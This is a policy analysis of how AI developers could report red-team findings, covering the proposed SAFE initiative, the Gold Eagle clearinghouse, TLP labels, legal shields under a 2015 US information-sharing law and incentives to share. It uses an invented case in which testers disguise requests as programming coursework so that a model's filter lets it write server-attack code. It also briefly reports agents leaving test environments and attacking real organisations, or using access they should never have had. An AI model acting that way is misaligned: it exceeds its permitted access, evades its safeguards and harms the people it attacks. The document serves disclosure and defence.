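- publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days, where appropriate
- report on repairs within 90 days.

Members would have to report an incident even if they had believed the environment was simulated. This would remove an obvious excuse for not reporting an agent that leaves a test and attacks a real company. Members would also preserve the prompts, the agent's actions and the credentials it used.

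In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs gives the best argument for a separate channel. When an agent uses access it should never have had, there may be no faulty code to patch and no entry to add to a catalogue of software flaws. He expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, because an agent that probes a boundary and fails doesn't make the news.

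SAFE still seems to be a draft, and the companies it most needs may not join. *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (Tech.eu, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the alliance's website listed more than 100 companies, including Microsoft, but not Google, Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. When asked whether rivals would really share, Nvidia's Mark Weatherford pointed to the number of participants and said hundreds more were waiting for approval. But other members, however many, can't make up for the absence of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents caused the incidents that led to the proposal. Without them, SAFE could help the companies that agents attack share information with each other, but members would learn much less about what happened inside the AI labs.

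### Gold Eagle and CERT/CC

The US government launched the Gold Eagle clearinghouse on 14 July 2026 to deal with weaknesses in ordinary software, which AI models now find in large numbers. Handling red-team reports about the models themselves is a different job. If a model finds a mistake in the code of a bank's payment system, for example, Gold Eagle is meant to help the bank's supplier correct it quickly. But the fact that Heron will write attack code is a weakness in the model itself, and no update to the payment system would change that.

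A single test can produce both kinds of finding. If Heron had broken into the laboratory server through a previously unknown flaw, Fenwick should have told the maker of the server software about the flaw and a testing body about Heron's ability to find it. But Heron used a publicly known weakness, so Fenwick has nothing to send to Gold Eagle.

Participation in Gold Eagle is voluntary, and National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* explains that it is separate from the framework for giving the government early access to models. The Treasury leads it, with help from the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, Gold Eagle checks incoming reports and removes duplicates. Reports that qualify then become cases in VINCE, an online platform for coordinating repairs.

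Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute hosts VINCE and runs the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), whose analysts handle the cases through coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The person who found a flaw tells the coordinator privately, the coordinator brings in every affected supplier, and the parties agree on a fix before anyone publishes. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* aims for the agency, the supplier and the finder to publish at the same time, so that users learn about the flaw and the fix together. VINCE also accepts anonymous reports, but according to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, anonymity limits how far the finder can join in the discussion.

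This is a good model for AI findings in most respects. One organisation has the job of finding out who else has the problem, and the first supplier doesn't decide alone when others hear about it. But the model relies on a complete fix. A supplier can repair a payment system and publish the correction, whereas Fenwick's retrained filter still failed against 9 of 200 new variations.

Security specialists interviewed a month after the launch doubted that Gold Eagle could handle even its own job. In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), Katie Moussouris, who runs a company that advises on vulnerability disclosure, said that CERT/CC lacked the money for enough analysts. Without more analysts, reports could wait for weeks or months. She thought that the Treasury lacked the relationships the work depends on, but also that a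 clearinghouse could be valuable if it checked reports, removed duplicates and sent fixes to everyone affected. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI security firm Corridor, saw no need for the government to step in and said that private companies were doing a great job. Some of the critics sell security services or run competing projects, so their doubts about a public rival deserve somewhat less weight. Moussouris's point about staff is easy to check, and anyone who proposes sending AI findings to CERT/CC should ask how many analysts would read them.

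Participants also don't know enough about who will see what they send. Gold (2026) reported in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* that the White House declined to name the companies involved. According to Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026), the announcement also didn't explain how long findings would stay among participants, or whether a software company could warn its own customers. An AI reporting scheme should answer both questions before it accepts its first report.

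### The missing American centre and the British route

Many American industries have an information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC, through which companies exchange warnings about attacks. Firms can set one up themselves. In 2026 AT&T and seven other telecoms companies founded one with their own security chiefs on the board, according to ExecutiveBiz's *AT&T, Seven Others Establish C2 ISAC Cyber Group*.

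The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI-ISAC, which would be the first such centre not tied to one industry. The centre does not appear to exist yet. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). The government does not seem to have announced since then that it has opened.

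The centre might not have solved Fenwick's problem anyway. The plan's stated purpose was to share threat information across critical infrastructure, and the companies that run power stations and hospitals need a warning they can act on, not the details of Heron's filter. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues for using the centres that industries already have. IT-ISAC is itself one of those centres, but its argument makes sense for this kind of warning. If criminals start using Heron against water companies, WaterISAC already has the contacts to warn them.

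CISA (2025) describes another route in its playbook. Partners in its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a group of agencies and companies, can voluntarily share information about incidents and weaknesses that involve AI systems, and the playbook sets out what CISA would do with it. Since then, according to Stamos, the Trump administration has hollowed out CISA, ended an important mechanism for collaboration and frozen many partnerships. Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA was also missing from the White House's newest AI security project in October. A firm that plans to use the playbook should first check that CISA still has staff to receive its report.

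In Britain, a developer can brief UK AISI about its model, though the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the more natural recipient for an ordinary software flaw. UK AISI also publishes warnings. In August 2026 it reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had carried out sustained and potentially harmful activity against real people and organisations. Reporting in Britain depends heavily on relationships. There appears to be no standard form for red-team findings and no public rule on which ones UK AISI will pass to other agencies or to its American counterpart. Fenwick should get written confirmation of what UK AISI will share, and with whom, before sending it the exact wording of an attack.

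### One finding in three versions

If a firm prepares more than one version of its report, a recipient can warn others without revealing the attack. The Frontier Model Forum has tried this idea with biological safety tests. Its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) describes a three-tier approach to sharing the results, which weighs the benefits of openness against the risk of spreading dangerous information or drawing attention to it.

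Security teams use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) to show how widely a document may be shared. Its labels are maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. Only the individuals named as recipients may see a TLP:RED document. TLP:AMBER lets recipients share a document with colleagues and clients who need it, while TLP:AMBER+STRICT limits sharing to their own organisation. TLP:GREEN allows sharing within a professional community, but not in public. TLP:CLEAR sets no limits, and WaterISAC's notice *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) carries that label.

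Suppose Fenwick's testers got past the filter by presenting their requests as exercises from a programming course. The company could divide the finding like this.

| | Full version | Defensive version | Public summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | TLP:AMBER+STRICT | TLP:AMBER | TLP:CLEAR |
| Readers | Staff at the testing body who work on the case | Security teams at other developers | Anyone |
| What it contains | Exact requests, the code Heron wrote, full logs and filter settings | The coursework disguise, the reason the filter missed it, success rates and harmless test requests | "Testers got Heron 2 to write code for breaking into servers in 46 of 200 attempts. After a repair, the original attack failed 200 times, but new variations worked in 9 of 200." |
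| What it leaves out | Customers, prices and launch plans | Working attacks, the resulting code and Fenwick's name | The disguise and the filter's mistake |
| What readers can do | Repeat the test and judge the danger | Check their own models | Ask whether Fenwick should release Heron 2 |

TLP:RED is too restrictive for the full version because the analyst who opened it could not show it to the colleague who runs the tests. Ordinary TLP:AMBER suits the defensive version because some of a developer's business customers run their own filters and need to adjust them.

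The defensive version still carries some risk, because a skilled reader who knows about the coursework disguise could probably rebuild the attack in an afternoon. But leaving the disguise out as well would warn other developers that something is wrong without telling them what to test. The public summary has to include the bad results from the retest. Otherwise, Fenwick could use the safest label to publish only what makes it look good.

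The labels have no legal force by themselves, so they work only among people who expect to deal with each other again. A court order or a public records request can override them.

### When other developers need to know

Fenwick hasn't tried its attack on other developers' models, but it might work on a competitor's chatbot that millions of people already use. A rule that required proof before any warning would leave those users exposed while the companies waited for someone to test the attack.

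The testing body should pass on the defensive version when the attack works on a second developer's model, or when there is good reason to think it might and the possible harm is serious. It should do so the same day if the finding calls for an urgent notice. A week is reasonable for other findings, as it gives the body time to try the attack on models it can already access. These periods are judgements, like the deadlines in the sample rule.

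Fenwick may want everyone to wait until its own filter works. That would be reasonable if only Heron had the problem. But Heron is unreleased and other affected models may already be released, so waiting would protect Fenwick's reputation while leaving other companies' users at risk. The testing body can limit the damage to Fenwick's reputation by sending the warning itself without naming the source. This also reduces the contact between competitors that worries antitrust lawyers.

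The full version should go to far fewer people. Suppose each organisation that holds it has a 2 per cent chance, independently of the others, of leaking it before developers finish their repairs. With n organisations, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98^n. That is about 11 per cent for six organisations, the size of the Forum, and about 91 per cent for 120, roughly the size of the alliance behind SAFE. The 2 per cent is invented, but even a much lower figure would leave a worrying risk of a leak among 120 organisations.

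A software company that has no fix can tell customers to switch the product off for a while. An AI developer has the same option with a model, but will strongly resist using it. If other developers find that the attack works on their models and they cannot stop it either, they should tell the testing body, because a weakness that five companies cannot fix matters more than one that only Fenwick has failed to fix.

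### Secrecy, scrutiny and how long the public should wait

The case for secrecy is stronger for AI models than for most software. A published software flaw becomes less useful to attackers as customers install the fix. But a jailbreak may keep working in new variations for years, and a description of it may help attackers against models that nobody has tested. Even the news that a model can help with a pathogen may attract people who would never have thought to try. Firms will also share less if they expect their reports to reach the press.

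However, companies and agencies in a closed circle have reasons to stay quiet that have little to do with safety. The company wants to launch its product, and the agency may have promised ministers that the voluntary system works. The NSA, which the executive order gives a role in setting up Gold Eagle, also collects foreign intelligence and may see some value in a flaw that remains unfixed. Outsiders can notice a weak test or an overlooked risk, and they can ask why a company released a model with a known problem. Attackers may also target small organisations that belong to no sharing scheme.

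Most of this disagreement concerns two separate things, how an attack works and the fact that it exists. The argument for secrecy is very strong for working instructions, and those for mass-casualty weapons should probably never become public. The argument is much weaker for a count of successful and failed attacks. The main exception is a released model with a serious, unrepaired weakness, because even a short notice could prompt attackers to look for it.

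Deadlines for publishing red-team findings could build on existing ones. CERT/CC has long published software flaws by default 45 days after the first report, whether or not a repair exists. SAFE's draft allows 30 days for the first public account of an incident and 90 for news of repairs. For red-team findings, a firm could publish its summary on the day it releases the model or 90 days after the full report, whichever comes first. If publication would still put people in danger, the testing body could extend the delay by 45 days at a time and record its reason. It should publish the number of extensions every year, because extensions tend to become routine when nobody counts them.

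Under this scheme, Fenwick could not launch Heron 2 in January and wait until spring to mention the filter, but it could still leave the coursework disguise out of the public summary.

### Leaks, dead ends and duplicates

Moussouris warned that Gold Eagle's central database of unfixed weaknesses was a "juicy target for adversaries" and asked why anyone would attack a thousand companies if one database held the best of what they knew. An AI scheme can give attackers less to steal by leaving the exact attacks with the firms. The testing body would hold an index and read the full version on the firm's system when it needed to. It could also keep a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if someone edits the file, so that the firm could not alter the evidence later without being noticed.

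A report can also reach a trustworthy agency and go no further, sometimes because of a promise of confidentiality. Gold Eagle is meant to coordinate findings across government, but the Treasury has promised banks that their scan results will stay private and away from regulators, according to American Banker's *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*. The Treasury will find it hard to do both, because sharing a bank's result widely may break that promise, while withholding it may cause another agency to miss a warning. A reporting form could avoid some of this trouble by listing the likely onward recipients and asking the firm to approve each one when it files. Within five working days, the testing body should tell the firm who has received the report, so that the firm can ask why if nobody has.

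Duplicate reports can overwhelm the people who receive them, as has happened in open-source software. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, said in May 2026 that its private security mailing list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers with the same AI tools kept finding the same flaws. The team behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, went from about nine security messages a month to about 70. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* counts at least five new projects and coalitions, announced within two months, that aim to help handle the reports. Each may be useful, but together they give researchers at least five more places to send a report.

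Red-team findings could be duplicated in the same way. If five developers each discover the coursework disguise and report it to three bodies, officials receive 15 reports of one problem and may conclude that it is spreading. Every finding should therefore carry one reference number, which the first recipient assigns and everybody else keeps. A common machine-readable format, such as the one FLARE-AI uses, would help software find probable matches, though a person should confirm them.

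Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive that every vulnerability would come with "some flowchart about who you tell in what order." A standard can supply such a flowchart. This one covers the voluntary routes in the United States and Britain and does not replace any legal duty to report.

| What the firm found | Tell first | Then |
|---|---|---|
| Its agent broke into another organisation | That organisation, at once | CAISI and the NSA, or UK AISI and the NCSC |
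| Its model found an unknown flaw in somebody's software | The software's maker | CERT/CC, if several makers have the same flaw or the maker doesn't answer |
| Its model has a dangerous capability | CAISI or UK AISI | Other developers only if the finding would help them protect their own models |
| An attack gets past its safeguards and may work on other models | CAISI or UK AISI | Other developers, in the defensive version |
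| Criminals are using its model against one industry | Known victims and the police | That industry's sharing centre |

When a finding fits two rows, the firm should tell anyone in immediate danger first and put the same reference number on everything it sends afterwards.

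## Protecting those who report from legal harm

Before Fenwick sends its finding to CAISI, its lawyers will ask who could use the report against the company. The closest answer in American law is the 2015 Act, which Congress passed to encourage companies to warn each other and the government about cyberattacks. It gives companies that share such warnings five main protections, but it covers only some red-team findings and expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it.

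### Five protections

Courts must promptly dismiss any lawsuit against a private company for sharing or receiving a "cyber threat indicator" or a "defensive measure" in line with the Act. Under the U.S. Code, this protection covers only the sharing itself. If criminals use Heron 2 to break into a hospital, the hospital cannot sue Fenwick for telling the government about the coursework disguise, but it can still sue Fenwick for releasing a model with a weak filter, which is the kind of lawsuit that firms fear most.

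Protection from lawsuits also depends on where the report goes. A company that shares with the federal government has to use a process run by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), except for follow-up conversations and a regulated company's contact with its own regulator. The think tank CNAS (2026) also describes the protection as stronger for information that goes through DHS. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, so a report sent straight there probably wouldn't be protected. The president can designate another agency, possibly Commerce, to run a second process after giving Congress 30 days' notice, but the Act rules out the Defense Department and the NSA.

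Competitors can exchange indicators and defensive measures, and help each other prevent or investigate attacks, without breaking antitrust law. This exemption covers only cybersecurity work. Under the U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption*, it does not permit price-fixing, boycotts, or exchanges of customer lists or competitive plans. If the coursework disguise counts as an indicator, Fenwick can warn a competitor about it but should leave out Heron's launch date.

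Under this provision, sharing information with the federal government does not waive legal privilege or trade secret protection. This removes part of the reason lawyers give for showing regulators as little as possible. But the provision covers only sharing with the federal government, so a firm that sends a privileged document to another developer may still lose the privilege. Nor does the provision make a document privileged if it wasn't already.

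Agencies must withhold the shared material from anyone who asks for it under federal or state freedom-of-information laws. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) gives court proceedings as an example of disclosure the Act protects against. But the exemption refers to laws that require disclosure of information or records, and doesn't clearly stop a plaintiff from demanding the firm's own copy in discovery.

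Finally, no federal, state or local government may use the material to regulate a company's "lawful activities" or take enforcement action over them, although the material may inform new cybersecurity rules. Because the limit covers only lawful activities, an attorney general who says the company broke the law can argue that it doesn't apply. Agencies may also use the material to respond to specific threats of death or serious economic harm, and to prosecute certain crimes, including fraud and espionage.

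The Act would probably have done little to protect OpenAI in California, because it doesn't stop officials from using facts they lawfully learn elsewhere, such as from a company's public posts.

### What the sharer must do

The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* sets most of the conditions. A company that wants the protections has to:

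- share for a cybersecurity purpose, meaning to protect an information system or its data from a threat or vulnerability
- protect classified information
- guard the indicator or defensive measure against unauthorised access
- remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat, or use software that does so
- obey any lawful limits that the original source placed on material the company received
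- use the DHS process if it wants the lawsuit shield for a report to the federal government.

A red-team log may contain real customers' names if testers copied old conversations into their prompts, so somebody has to check it before the firm shares it.

The 2015 Act leaves contracts in force, so an outside tester who signed a non-disclosure agreement is still bound by that agreement. The Act neither requires anyone to share information nor penalises those who don't, and it doesn't affect reporting duties under other laws. Lawmakers who make reports compulsory, as the sample rule does, should therefore write protections into the same law rather than rely on the Act.

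### Whether a red-team finding qualifies

The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) describes a cyber threat indicator as information "necessary to describe or identify", among other things, a security vulnerability or a method of defeating a security control, the two that matter most for red teams. A vulnerability is any feature of hardware, software or procedure that could help someone defeat a security control, so both depend on what a security control is. The Code defines it as a control that protects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system or its data, which means it stops people from reading, altering or shutting down things they shouldn't.

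A defensive measure is something applied to an information system to detect, prevent or reduce a known or suspected threat or vulnerability. Anything that damages or breaks into another party's system without permission does not qualify.

A flaw in the software around a model is the easiest case. Suppose Fenwick's testers find that Heron's programming interface accepts expired passwords, which lets a former customer read other customers' conversations. The flaw is a vulnerability and the repair is a defensive measure, just as they would be if the software led to a payroll database instead of an AI model.

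The coursework disguise is a harder case. Fenwick's lawyer would call the output filter a security control because it stops people from obtaining code that breaks into servers. The definition refers to "an information system", so the servers need not belong to Fenwick. An opposing lawyer would reply that the filter controls what Heron writes and isn't installed on any of the servers at risk. She could add that a "cybersecurity threat" excludes an action that only breaches consumer terms of service, and that many jailbreaks do only that. Fenwick's argument is reasonable, but it may not succeed.

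The result also depends on the safeguard's purpose. A trick that makes a model reveal another user's files is a strong candidate because it defeats a control on data, while one that gets a homework helper to give away the answer to a fractions problem is a very weak candidate.

Now suppose Fenwick tests an internal model that has no safeguards and finds that it gives novices good advice on growing a dangerous pathogen. This finding almost certainly falls outside the definition, because nobody has defeated a control and the danger is to people's health rather than to computers. Yet officials would want to hear about it more than about the expired passwords.

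A dangerous cyber capability may be partly covered. If Heron finds an unknown flaw in a bank's software, that flaw is an indicator, but Heron's ability to find such flaws in three out of ten programs probably isn't.

| Invented finding | Cyber threat indicator? | Is the remedy a defensive measure? |
|---|---|---|
| The interface accepts expired passwords | Yes | Yes, the software repair |
| The coursework disguise gets attack code past the filter | Arguable | Arguable, the retrained filter |
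| A model without safeguards helps novices grow a pathogen | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not, even if the firm trains the model to refuse |

Even when a finding qualifies, the Act may not protect the whole report. Staff hours, remaining doubts and a manager's decision to launch anyway are not obviously "necessary to describe or identify" a vulnerability. Fenwick should put the technical details in a separate attachment, labelled as proprietary and as shared under the Act. The restricted sheet in the reporting form already contains most of these details.

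These readings are untested, and no court appears to have decided whether a jailbreak is a cyber threat indicator. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Act does not specifically address AI. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, published *AI and Cybersecurity*, a review based partly on experts' views. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports that experts were concerned that uncertainty about liability was a key reason for reluctance to share information about AI tools. GAO also found that AI-specific threats are difficult to report under a law that predates generative AI.

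Congress could remove much of the doubt by adding two items to the definition of an indicator: a method of defeating an AI model's safeguard against serious harm, and evidence that a model can substantially help someone cause such harm. It would also have to widen the definition of "cybersecurity purpose", or a firm that reported the pathogen finding would still not meet the first condition for protection.

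### Two lapses and another deadline

Congress gave the Act a ten-year life and has since renewed it only for months at a time.

| Dates | Status |
|---|---|
| 18 December 2015 to 30 September 2025 | In force for its original term |
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed during a government shutdown |
| To 30 January 2026 | In force under a short extension |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed again |
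| To 30 September 2026 | In force under a funding law signed on 3 February |
| To 11 December 2026 | In force under another stopgap |

The February law changed only the expiry date, as Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* explains. It applied retroactively from the original expiry, according to Brown (2026) in *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. Companies that shared information during the 2025 lapse therefore appear to have regained their protection, but they could not have known at the time that they would.

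Anything a company shares before the Act lapses stays protected afterwards. A qualifying finding that Fenwick sent to DHS on 10 December would keep its protection whatever Congress did. If Fenwick waited until 14 December and the Act had lapsed, the finding would be protected only if Congress again renewed the Act retroactively.

The House has passed a defence policy bill that would extend the Act through 2035. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that section 1706 of the bill would also define AI and address AI used strictly for cybersecurity. The section seems to be aimed at the tools defenders use, not at findings about models, so it might still be unclear after a ten-year renewal whether the Act covers the coursework disguise.

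The defence bill is stuck in the Senate, where a vote to begin debate on it failed by 50 to 46 in July. The main obstacles are the war with Iran and the bill's cost, which are unrelated to cyber threats. Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, also opposes the Act itself. He wants any long renewal to bar federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Senators Gary Peters, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, have proposed a ten-year renewal without that ban.

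The defence bill was still pending on 3 December, eight days before the funding deadline, according to The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026). Republicans lose control of both chambers on 3 January, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls the bill's future uncertain. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* said another short funding law looked inevitable, but party leaders had not agreed on one. The September stopgap extended the Act, and the next one could do the same.

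### What happened to sharing in the 2025 lapse

The Congressional Research Service warned in May 2026 that without the Act, companies might be less willing to share, and that private exchange and the market for cybersecurity services "may collapse". In a July letter quoted in Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026), industry groups warned that a lapse would put Gold Eagle "fundamentally at risk".

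Sharing doesn't seem to have fallen so dramatically during the 2025 lapse. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* concluded that the lapse had a limited effect on sharing. In October 2026 Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat data, said he hadn't seen much change without a long-term renewal. Neither source compares the number of reports before and during the lapse, so a moderate fall could have gone unnoticed.

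Several things might also have kept sharing going for six weeks but not for two years. Companies could reasonably expect Congress to renew a popular law, and many already had agreements with each other. The government's automated feed mainly distributes indicators from its own agencies, so it could keep running even if companies contributed less.

The forecasts that sharing would collapse look exaggerated for a short lapse in legal protection. They may be closer to the truth for AI findings, because a developer deciding whether to file its first report has no established habit of sharing. A scheme for red-team results should therefore put as much protection as possible into signed agreements, including limits on who may read a report and what they may use it for. These agreements would remain in force during a lapse, although they could not bind a court or another agency.

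### Outside testers

The 2015 Act does little for someone who tests a model without the developer's permission. It protects sharing a finding but not the test that produced it, and it leaves terms of service in force. If those terms forbid trying to bypass safeguards, a researcher who reports a jailbreak also admits to violating the terms. The company could close her account, and she might fear a lawsuit under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking.

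In March 2024 more than 100 researchers and other experts signed an open letter, *A Safe Harbor for Independent AI Evaluation*, asking developers to promise two protections. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith research from lawsuits if the researcher followed accepted disclosure rules. A technical safe harbour would stop companies from suspending researchers' accounts for doing such research. The technical protection probably matters more from day to day, since a company can close an account quickly and without going to court.

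*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes that cover more than ordinary security bugs and include legal safe harbours, and better ways to pass a report to every developer it affects. FLARE-AI later put the standard report into practice, but a standard report does not give the person filing it legal protection.

HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward outsiders for finding security flaws, published a ready-made promise in January 2026, the *Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor*. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action over it, make limited exceptions to terms of service that would prevent it, and support the researcher if someone else brings a claim. HackerOne has a commercial interest in more companies inviting outside testers, but shared wording saves researchers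 from interpreting a different policy for every model.

The promise covers only systems that the company owns or controls. If a researcher tests a tutoring app that another firm has built on Heron, Fenwick's promise would not stop the app's maker from suing her. It wouldn't bind a prosecutor either, though written authorisation would help the researcher because liability under the federal hacking law depends largely on whether access was authorised.

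A reporting standard should require every participating developer to make such a promise, and to let any outside tester, including paid contractors, tell CAISI or UK AISI about a finding within the standard's scope without asking the developer first. In return, testers should use their own accounts, stop if they reach other people's data, and not publish working attacks until the agency and the developer have had time to act.

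### Confidentiality in the EU and Britain

The EU protects a company's secrets much better than it protects the company from enforcement. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and others who apply the law to keep the information they obtain confidential. They must protect trade secrets, including source code, request only strictly necessary data, keep it secure, and delete it once they no longer need it. The same duties cover documents that developers of general-purpose models give the AI Office, though authorities can still exchange information and issue warnings.

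Article 78 does not stop the AI Office from using a Model Report to investigate the developer, nor does it give the developer immunity from private lawsuits. The Commission can fine a developer that has broken the rules. Fenwick could be fairly confident that no competitor would read its filter settings, but regulators or litigants might still use an honest account of its 4.5 per cent failure rate against it. The EU has less need to offer immunity because it can demand much of this information by law.

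Britain has no close equivalent of the 2015 Act for AI findings. UK AISI is part of a government department, so anyone can ask for its records under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. Officials can refuse if a company supplied the information in confidence and could sue over its release. They can also refuse if release would harm commercial interests, unless the public interest in disclosure is stronger. Information from the NCSC has firmer protection because the centre belongs to GCHQ, an intelligence agency.

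None of these exemptions prevents a court or regulator from obtaining the company's own records. Outside testers in Britain also face the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which makes unauthorised access a crime and, as originally passed, has no defence for good-faith research. A developer that briefs UK AISI should get a written agreement on how officials may use the report, and a tester should get written permission before starting.

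### Whether immunity lets firms leave dangers unfixed

A firm could try to report a danger, claim immunity and launch without fixing it. The 2015 Act leaves some room for this because it does not require a company that receives a warning to act on it.

Suppose the coursework disguise does count as an indicator. Fenwick reports it through DHS in December and releases Heron 2 in January without testing its plan to suspend accounts. In March a criminal uses the disguise to break into a clinic. The clinic can still sue Fenwick over the release, and a state attorney general can still subpoena the test logs. But the report would be harder to use against Fenwick, which could also argue that the investigation was based on protected material.

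The objection is therefore fairly weak against the 2015 Act's narrow protection. It would be very strong against a law that excused a firm from responsibility for any danger it had reported, because a developer could then protect itself by filing a short form and leave everyone else with the risk.

But the narrow shield doesn't deal with the fear that a plaintiff will quote the report in court. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 offers a useful compromise. It keeps a company's incident report, and documents written solely to prepare it, out of evidence and discovery, but leaves the company's other records open. Congress could adapt that approach for red-team reports, with conditions such as these:

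1. No court or agency may use a red-team report, or drafts written solely to prepare it, as evidence against the firm that filed it, except as these conditions allow.
2. Test logs, emails and employees' knowledge remain as open to courts and investigators as if the firm had never reported.
3. Within 30 days of reporting, the firm names the person responsible for the repair and sets a date no more than 90 days away. If no repair exists, it explains how it will limit the harm by that date.
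4. The agency that received the report may extend the date, and must record why.
5. If the firm misses the date, or releases the model before taking the steps it promised, the agency may give the report to a regulator for use in a case about that failure.
6. A firm loses protection if it knowingly files a false or misleading report, or punishes the person who found the flaw.
7. A report does not replace a warning to people in danger or limit their right to compensation.

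Lawyers would probably object most to a firm losing protection because it missed a deadline, since they want to be certain a client is protected before they let it report anything. To reduce this risk, the conditions let the firm propose the deadline, and it keeps its protection if it has taken the promised steps by then, even if some attacks still work.

Firms would also be less comfortable reporting to CAISI if it could pass their reports to a regulator, and some might share less. But CAISI could do so only after a firm had broken its own written commitment. Fenwick's commitment would be to test the account suspensions before launching Heron 2. If it launched without testing them, CAISI could send the FTC the page on which Fenwick had admitted that they were untested.

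## Making it worth a firm's while to report

Legal protection would make reporting safer for Fenwick, but it wouldn't give the company a reason to do it. Fenwick pays for the staff time and bears whatever legal risk remains, while most of the benefit goes to other developers and the public. Economists who study the sharing of computer security information described this problem more than 20 years ago.

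### Who pays for a report and who gains

The numbers in this model are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. Five developers, including Fenwick, each have a finding that the others could use. A firm loses 3 by reporting its finding. Each of the other four firms gains 1, because it can fix the same weakness early, and the public gains 2. The benefits total 6, so each report produces a net gain of 3, but a firm that is the only one to report still loses 3.

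If all five report, each receives 4, gives up 3 and gains 1. A firm that kept quiet while the others reported would still receive 4 and give up nothing. All five have the same incentive to free-ride, so none reports.

Now suppose only contributors receive reports. Fenwick gets nothing if it stays out, and gains 4 − 3 = 1 if it joins the four others. A 10 per cent risk of a legal loss of 20 is an average loss of 2, which turns Fenwick's gain of 1 into a loss of 1. Cutting the risk to 2 per cent reduces the average legal loss to 0.4, so Fenwick gains 0.6.

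| Other firms that report | No legal risk | 10% legal risk | 2% legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | −1 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0 | −2 | −0.4 |
| 2 | −1 | −3 | −1.4 |
| 0 | −3 | −5 | −3.4 |

A club like this is fragile. Even when the legal risk is as low as 2 per cent, Fenwick gains only if all four other firms take part. If one of them refuses, the rest have a reason to leave. The first firm to join also loses until the others follow.

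A government could make the club more stable by giving each contributor something worth 2, which is what the public gains from a report. With a 2 per cent legal risk, Fenwick would then gain 0.6 even if only two other firms reported.

### Two models of voluntary sharing

*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two firms that spend money to prevent breaches and can share what they learn. Although sharing carries no direct cost or legal risk in the model, neither firm shares when given the choice. If an outside body enforces sharing, both firms' total costs fall.

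A simple example shows why, again with invented numbers. Each firm needs protection worth 10, and when one firm shares, half of what it spends also protects the other. If both share, each spends about 6.7 and gets the other 3.3 from its partner. If firm A stops sharing, firm B has to spend the full 10. Half of that still protects A, so A spends only 5. B gets nothing back and has no reason to keep sharing. If B stops too, both spend 10.

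Sharing also doesn't always improve security. In one example from Gordon and colleagues, a firm that receives help cuts its own spending so much that its chance of a breach rises slightly. An AI developer that received a competitor's jailbreaks might likewise do less red teaming of its own. An agency running a sharing scheme should therefore check whether members' testing hours fall after they join.

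Their remedy is to charge each firm for the other's actual losses and pay it a fixed subsidy, set so that the payments cancel out when both firms behave ideally. But the organisation running the scheme would need to know each firm's potential losses and how that firm's spending affects the risk of a breach, and nobody has that information for AI models. In the model, a breached firm bears the loss itself. If a criminal uses Heron 2 to break into a clinic, however, most of the loss falls on the clinic and its patients, so Fenwick has even less reason to share than the firms in the model.

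*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) reaches a more hopeful result by including customers in its model. Two competing firms decide how much to invest in security and how much information to share, then set prices. Sharing may hurt a firm if news of its breaches leaks. The paper cites a security company that cut ties with CERT, the software vulnerability coordinator, in 2003 after accusing it of passing information to third parties. But sharing can also reassure customers about both firms' products, and when it does, one firm's sharing encourages the other to share and invest more. This incentive is stronger when the firms are larger and customers can switch between their products more easily.

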